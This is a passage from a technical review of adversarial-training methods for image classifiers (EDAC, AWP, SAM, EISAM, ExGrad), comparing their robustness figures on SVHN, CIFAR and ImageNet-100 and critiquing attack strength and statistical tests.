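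The SVHN figures show one of the same symptoms. Going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered EDAC's accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.7 for the plain model, so the 20-step attack had not converged. The single-step variant has almost the same discrepancy as EDAC, which suggests that the certainty penalty, not the separate step, is responsible. But the penalty doesn't cause it everywhere, since EDAC's gap between PGD-20 and AutoAttack was only 6.2 points on SVHN with the small network.

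The most useful further test would be to report AutoAttack's four attacks separately for this model. If Square Attack causes most of the drop in accuracy, the cause is gradient masking. If the cross-entropy version of PGD causes most of it, the fixed step size of ordinary PGD is the more likely explanation. Running PGD on rescaled logits would show how much the model's confidence contributes. These tests should all use several seeds, because the results for TRADES varied so much with the seed.

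Li and colleagues also use a direct measure of whether an attack has converged, the first-order stationary condition. For a perturbed image $x'$ it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle x + \delta - x',\; \nabla_x L(x') \rangle,$$

the amount by which the loss could still rise within the budget if it kept its current slope. It is zero when every colour value with a nonzero gradient is already at the edge of the budget in the right direction. A large value means the attack stopped too soon or got lost. The measure grows with the size of the gradient, which EDAC may change by shrinking the logits, so a fair comparison with plain training would divide by that size.

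AutoAttack alone is enough to reject the 68% figure, but the 50.42% it gives may also be too high. RobustBench records cases where AutoAttack overestimated a model's robustness. One CIFAR-10 model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once evaluators added adversarial examples made on the model it was based on. A similar test would be easy to run here, by attacking the plain SVHN model and testing the EDAC model on the resulting examples. Even a small correction would erase the 0.9-point gain.

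The results for 2-norm perturbations deserve some caution for the same reason. With a budget of 128/255, EDAC raised the best checkpoint by 2.7 points on SVHN, 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, but Zhang and colleagues measured these gains only with PGD-20. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes how sensitive such measurements are to the attack's settings.

### Adding EDAC to other methods

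EDAC can go in front of any method that generates adversarial examples during training. Zhang and colleagues combined it with TRADES and MART. They also added it to adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which trains against small harmful changes to the weights, and to consistency regularisation, which encourages similar predictions on differently augmented copies of an attacked image. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the small network.

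| Method | Best, without EDAC | Best, with EDAC | Last, without EDAC | Last, with EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 48.06% | 48.96% | 44.99% | 46.40% |
| MART | 46.01% | 47.69% | 44.68% | 47.24% |
| Plain + AWP | 49.33% | 49.96% | 48.75% | 49.80% |
| TRADES + AWP | 49.92% | 50.63% | 49.54% | 50.51% |
| MART + AWP | 47.01% | 47.73% | 46.53% | 47.47% |
| Plain + consistency | 48.48% | 49.46% | 48.08% | 49.00% |
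| TRADES + consistency | 47.77% | 48.19% | 47.75% | 48.15% |
| MART + consistency | 45.73% | 48.59% | 45.53% | 48.28% |

EDAC helped in every case, but usually by less than a point when AWP or consistency regularisation was also used. Zhang and colleagues found that both lower adversarial certainty on their own, so EDAC would have less certainty left to reduce.

Adding EDAC to plain adversarial training gave 48.20% at the best checkpoint and 42.78% at the last. AWP alone did better at both, with 49.33% and 48.75%, and nearly eliminated robust overfitting. TRADES alone came within 0.2 points of EDAC at the best checkpoint. These figures give little reason to choose EDAC as the only addition to plain adversarial training.

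The TRADES and MART figures for CIFAR-10 with the small network are the same in the first and fourth versions of the paper. The fourth version adds results on SVHN and CIFAR-100, where EDAC improved both methods' best checkpoints by 0.6 to 1.8 points. In the first version, EDAC improved TRADES by 1.1 points and MART by 1.9 on CIFAR-10 with the large network.

The gains over AWP and consistency regularisation are small, so Zhang and colleagues tested them for significance. They compared the twelve AutoAttack figures without EDAC in the last six rows of the table against the twelve with EDAC. The result is $t = 2.14$, just above the 5% threshold of 2.07.

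The test treats the 24 figures as independent, but the best and last checkpoints of a method come from the same training run. It also ignores the pairing between each method's results with and without EDAC. A paired test on only the best checkpoints gives a mean gain of 1.05 points and a $t$ of 2.86, above the threshold of 2.57, so the improvement is still statistically significant. Nearly half of that mean comes from MART with consistency regularisation, and the other five methods gained 0.7 points on average.

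Neither calculation measures the variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues mention repeated trials, but their test uses only the reported figures, all from one data set and one network. The test supports the claim that EDAC tends to help this family of methods in that setting, but it can't be used to estimate how often a new run with EDAC would beat a new run without it.

### EDAC on the leaderboard's scale

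A brief literature search found no independent replication of EDAC, and in April 2026 it was not on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 leaderboard. The top CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 then had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, twenty points above EDAC's best result. That model, a WideResNet-94-16, is much larger and was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, so the training step does not explain most of the difference.

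Entries without extra data are a fairer comparison. On WideResNet-34-10, AWP reached 56.17% and EDAC reached 53.33%. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped plain training reached 53.42% on a network twice as wide. Among small networks, the best ResNet-18 without extra data reached 52.48%, compared with 50.63% for the best combination that included EDAC.

On CIFAR-100, the top model on RobustBench had 42.66% robust accuracy, again with synthetic images. AWP on WideResNet-34-10 had 28.86%, and EDAC's best was 27.08%.

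## Look-ahead steps on the weights: AWP, SAM and ExGrad

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which did better than EDAC on CIFAR-10 with the small network, computes its update much as extragradient does. It moves the weights temporarily, takes a gradient there and applies that gradient to the original weights. But the temporary move is to nearby weights with a higher loss, as in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a similar method for ordinary training.

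Let $g = \nabla L(\theta)$ be the gradient at the current weights. The updates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Gradient descent:} \quad & \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta) \\
\text{Extragradient:} \quad & \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta - \eta g) \\
\text{SAM:} \quad & \theta - \eta\nabla L\big(\theta + \rho\, g/\|g\|\big) \\
\text{AWP:} \quad & \theta - \eta\nabla L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta + v)
\end{aligned}$$

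where $\rho$ is the length of SAM's trial step and $v$ is an uphill step on the adversarial loss $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$. The extragradient line covers only the minimiser's side, with the other player held fixed.

### Uphill and downhill trial steps

On the loss $L = w^2/2$, with $w = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the methods do the following:

| Method | Where it takes the gradient | New weight | Long run |
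|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.90 | Converges to 0 |
| Extragradient | 0.9 | 0.91 | Converges to 0 |
| SAM | 1.5 | 0.85 | Alternates between about 0.026 and −0.026 |

SAM never settles at the minimum because its trial step always has length $\rho$, even nearby. Bartlett, Long and Bousquet (2023) prove in *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that on convex quadratics, SAM ends in a cycle from most random starting points.

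To first order in the trial step, an extragradient update is a gradient descent step on $L - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2$, and a SAM update is one on $L + \rho\|\nabla L\|$. The added term therefore slightly rewards large gradients in extragradient and penalises them in SAM.

SAM's penalty matters when a loss has several minima. At a minimum with curvature $c$, the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ is $c\rho^2/2$ above the minimum. With $\rho = 0.5$, the increase is 0.125 for $c = 1$ and 1.25 for $c = 10$, so SAM's objective is lower at the flatter of two equally deep minima.

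Extragradient also avoids very sharp minima, but for a different reason. Gradient descent can settle in a minimum only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$. Long and Bartlett (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and the Edge of Stability*, note that in network training the largest curvature often grows to about this value and then hovers there. For extragradient the limit is $1/\eta$, half as high. They derive a corresponding limit for SAM. In one dimension, a SAM step brings the weight closer to the minimum only if

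$$c\left(1 + \frac{\rho}{|w|}\right) < \frac2\eta.$$

With the settings above, $c$ must be below 13.3 at $w = 1$ and below 3.3 at $w = 0.1$, so the limit falls as SAM approaches the minimum.

### SAM in ordinary training

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM to reduce overfitting on clean images. They state the goal as a min-max problem,

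$$\min_\theta \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} L(\theta + v),$$

and approximate the inner maximum by treating the loss as linear near $\theta$, which gives the trial step $\rho\,g/\|g\|$. The exact gradient of the resulting objective would include a further term, because the trial step itself depends on $\theta$. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save computation. In a first experiment, including it made the results worse.

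Each SAM update needs two gradients, so Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs and reported the better of its two scores. On a WideResNet with basic data augmentation, SAM lowered the CIFAR-100 error from 18.8% to 16.5%. It also found flatter minima. In another test, the largest curvature of the loss at the end of training was about 1 with SAM and 24 without it.

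It is less clear why SAM works. Foret and colleagues motivate it with a bound on test loss that depends on the highest training loss near the current weights. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2022) argues that neither this bound nor convergence to flat minima fully explains the gains. For example, the bound concerns a single trial step for the whole training set, but SAM generalises better with a separate step for each small group of examples than with one step for a larger group.

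### AWP step by step

Wu, Xia and Wang brought the idea to adversarial training in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). They had noticed that the adversarial loss landscape around the weights stays flat until robust overfitting begins, then sharpens. Earlier researchers had missed this connection because they reused the same adversarial examples at every point they measured, whereas Wu and colleagues ran a new attack at each point.

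For each batch, AWP does the following:

1. Run ten PGD steps against the current weights $\theta$.
2. Compute the weight gradient on the perturbed images and move each layer $l$ uphill by $v_l = \gamma\|\theta_l\|\, g_l/\|g_l\|$.
3. Compute the weight gradient again at $\theta + v$, on the same perturbed images.
4. Remove $v$ and apply the second gradient from $\theta$.

The size of each layer's move is proportional to the norm of its weights. With $\gamma = 0.005$, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 moves by 0.1. A fixed size would make little sense, because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged.

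Unlike the image perturbations, $v$ is shared by the whole batch and has to raise its average loss.

AWP takes 12 forward-backward passes per batch, compared with 11 for plain adversarial training. Wu and colleagues measured about 8% more training time.

The table gives their results with the small network and a budget of 8/255, averaged over five runs. Robust accuracy is under PGD-20.

| Data set | Plain, best | AWP, best | Plain, last | AWP, last | Plain, clean | AWP, clean |
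|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36% | 59.12% | 44.49% | 55.87% | 92.18% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79% | 55.39% | 44.44% | 54.73% | 85.57% | 82.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22% | 30.71% | 20.82% | 30.28% | 56.33% | 54.19% |

(Clean accuracy is for the best checkpoint.)

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy by 10.3 points at the last checkpoint but only 2.6 at the best one, and it lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. It also improved robustness under AutoAttack, adding 1.4 points to plain adversarial training and 3.1 to TRADES on WideResNet-34-10.

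The direction of the weight perturbation matters. Random perturbations flattened the loss only when they were more than a hundred times as large as adversarial ones, and at that size they made the network hard to train.

A flatter loss does not guarantee higher robust accuracy. Among the methods Wu and colleagues compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the highest robust accuracy, because it ended training before the network had fitted the training set well. Similarly, setting $\gamma$ to 0.02 gave the flattest loss of the values tested for AWP but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images.

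*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports that small weight perturbations improved the best checkpoint somewhat, that large ones harmed it, and that most of AWP's gain came from suppressing robust overfitting.

### EISAM

EISAM, short for Extragradient-Inspired Sharpness-Aware Minimization, combines a downhill trial step with an uphill one. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning*, use the update

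$$y = \theta - s g, \qquad \theta^+ = y - \eta\nabla L\big(y + \rho\,g/\|g\|\big).$$

The step $s$ is a prediction step, meant to explore the loss before SAM's perturbation. Ideally, the perturbation would follow the gradient at $y$, but Fu and colleagues reuse $g$ to avoid computing a third gradient.

This shortcut removes most of the look-ahead. The prediction step and the perturbation now lie along the same line in opposite directions, so the update is equal to

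$$\theta^+ = \theta - s g - \eta\nabla L\left(\theta + (\rho - s\|g\|)\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right).$$

EISAM is therefore SAM with a slightly smaller radius, plus a small ordinary gradient step. With $\rho = 0.1$, $s = 0.001$ and a gradient of length 1, the radius shrinks from 0.1 to 0.099. Fu and colleagues recommend $s = 0.001$ and a learning rate of 0.05 for most of their CIFAR-100 networks, which makes the prediction step 2% of the learning rate. EISAM also continues from $y$ instead of returning to $\theta$, so it lacks a defining property of extragradient.

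EISAM's gains over SAM in clean accuracy are consistent but small:

| Data set | Networks | Gain over SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 convolutional networks | 0.1 to 0.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 convolutional networks | 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| ImageNet | 2 ResNets | 0.15 and 0.20 points |

Each figure averages three seeds. EISAM has one more setting to tune than SAM, and its search on CIFAR covered twice as many combinations. This extra tuning could account for part of such small gains. The largest gain over SAM was 2.6 points, on a set of yes/no reading questions, but three other variants of SAM came within half a point of EISAM there.

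Fu and colleagues attribute the gains to flatter minima, but their curvature measurements are mixed. On CIFAR-100 training images, the lowest value of the largest curvature was 50 for SAM and 77 for EISAM. On test images, it was 315 for EISAM and 979 for SAM, which was higher than the 798 for SGD.

Their theorem doesn't support the explanation either. For strongly convex losses, it bounds the generalisation error by a quantity proportional to $1/(1 - s\mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is the minimum curvature. This factor is 1 when $s = 0$ and grows with $s$, so at $s\mu = 0.1$ the bound is 23% looser than at $s = 0$, although Fu and colleagues describe it as tighter than the bound for SAM.

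EISAM needs two gradients per update, as SAM does, and took 1.7% longer per batch in an object-detection test. Fu and colleagues didn't test it under adversarial attack. When they call EISAM robust, they mainly mean that it is less sensitive to the choice of $\rho$.

Yu, Zhang and Kwok proposed adding a look-ahead to SAM before EISAM did, in *Improving Sharpness-Aware Minimization by Lookahead* (2024). They wanted to stop SAM from oscillating around saddle points, and they simplified the extrapolation to save computation.

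### ExGrad

ExGrad stands for "extrapolative gradient recomposition", so the resemblance to "extragradient" is a coincidence. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, start from AWP and let each batch decide how to combine three weight gradients:

- the gradient on clean images;
- the gradient on adversarial images;
- the AWP gradient, computed on adversarial images at perturbed weights.

From the same starting weights, ExGrad takes a trial step against each gradient, with a step size one tenth of the learning rate. It measures how each step changes the margin (the correct class's logit minus the largest wrong one) on each adversarial image, then restores the weights. Unlike extragradient, it computes only logits at these trial points, not gradients.

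Let $m_j$ be the margin on image $j$ and $\Delta_{ji}$ the change caused by virtual step $i$. ExGrad chooses the coefficients $\beta_i$ of the three gradients by maximising

$$\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^B \log\sigma\left(\frac{m_j + \sum_i \beta_i\Delta_{ji}}{s_j}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i\beta_i = 1, \quad \|\beta\|_2 \le R.$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the image's logits, which keeps images with large logits from dominating. The function $\log\sigma$ gives the most weight to images with small or negative margins. The problem is concave and has three variables, so its best solution is easy to find.

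The radius $R$ limits how far the coefficients can move from equal weights. Below $R = 0.707$ they must all be positive. At the larger radii that Ye and colleagues tested, the clean coefficient soon became negative in almost every batch. At $R = 1$, the average coefficients at the best checkpoints were −0.33 for clean, 0.60 for adversarial and 0.73 for AWP.

A negative coefficient on the clean gradient does not necessarily make the update work against clean accuracy, because the other two gradients usually point partly in the same direction. In the last 50 epochs, the complete update had a negative component along the clean gradient in no batches at $R = 0.8$, in 0.9% of batches at $R = 1.0$ and in 22% at $R = 1.2$.

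The table compares the methods on WideResNet-28-4, averaged over three seeds.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-20 | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% | 53.69% | 28.82% | 24.42% |
| AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% | 53.96% | 31.28% | 25.78% |
| ExGrad, $R = 0.8$ | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% | 57.80% | 32.71% | 27.53% |
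| ExGrad, $R = 1.0$ | 81.19% | 58.95% | 50.71% | 54.32% | 32.99% | 27.63% |
| ExGrad, $R = 1.2$ | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% | 50.70% | 32.49% | 26.77% |

ExGrad's best result is on CIFAR-100, where at $R = 0.8$ it beats AWP by 1.75 points under AutoAttack and 3.84 points on clean images. On CIFAR-10 its AutoAttack gain is 0.18 points, less than the variation between seeds.

Larger radii mostly improve accuracy against PGD and can reduce it against AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, increasing $R$ from 0.8 to 1.2 raises PGD-20 accuracy by 2.7 points but lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 1.3 points and clean accuracy by 4. On the larger WideResNet-34-10, $R = 1.2$ gives 61.21% under PGD-20 but only 51.00% under AutoAttack, less than plain adversarial training's 51.84%. ExGrad sets its coefficients to improve margins on PGD examples, so it may be fitting the model to that attack. Ye and colleagues acknowledge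 that the objective depends on the attack. They also selected each run's checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test set.

On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, ExGrad at $R = 0.8$ beat AWP by 2.15 points under AutoAttack. But AWP did worse than plain training there, and ExGrad beat plain training by only 0.55 points.

The ablations, on CIFAR-10 with $R = 1$, show how much each part contributes under PGD-20:

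| Version | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full ExGrad | 81.19% | 58.95% |
| Without the clean gradient | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| Without the adversarial gradient | 82.75% | 56.39% |
| Without the AWP gradient | 83.38% | 53.37% |
| Clean coefficient fixed at −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |
| All coefficients fixed at their averages | 80.85% | 58.35% |

Without the AWP gradient, ExGrad does no better than plain adversarial training. The virtual steps contribute much less. With fixed coefficients, which need no virtual steps during training, the method keeps about three quarters of its 2.5-point gain over AWP, although finding those coefficients required full ExGrad runs. Scaling every update to the length of the AWP gradient changed PGD-20 accuracy by less than 0.4 points, so larger updates don't explain the gain.

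These ablations include only PGD-20 results, so they don't show that subtracting the clean gradient improves robustness against stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack, full ExGrad is slightly worse than AWP at this radius.

An epoch takes 76 seconds with ExGrad, 52 with AWP and 44 with plain adversarial training. ExGrad takes 1.45 times as long as AWP, and its gain over AWP under AutoAttack is clear only on CIFAR-100.

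### Stability or regularisation?

AWP's gains probably come from regularisation rather than from a more stable min-max game. Its trial step goes in the opposite direction from extragradient's, and in the game $uv$, reversing both players' trial steps makes the divergence worse. AWP also finds a new weight perturbation for every batch and then discards it, so no opponent persists between batches for the weights to cycle with.

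Solving the inner problem more accurately doesn't seem to help either. Wu and colleagues tried one, five and ten steps for the weight perturbation and got almost the same robust accuracy each time. If AWP worked by bringing training closer to the solution of its stated min-max problem, the extra steps should have made some difference.

SAM's success in ordinary training supports the same conclusion, because ordinary training has no attacker to stabilise. Extragradient, by contrast, did worse than SGD in Mishchenko and colleagues' test of ordinary training. SAM also helps when training labels are wrong. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly changed, Foret and colleagues got 93.4% test accuracy with SAM and 68.8% with SGD. If robust overfitting is partly due to label noise, as Dong, Liu and Shang argue, AWP may help for a similar reason.

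A more direct test would be to run AWP with $-v$ in place of $v$. The trial step would then go downhill, as in extragradient, while the attack, the number of gradients and the size of the step stayed the same. This version should do at least as well as AWP if look-ahead stability is responsible for AWP's gains, and should lose most of those gains if flatness is responsible.
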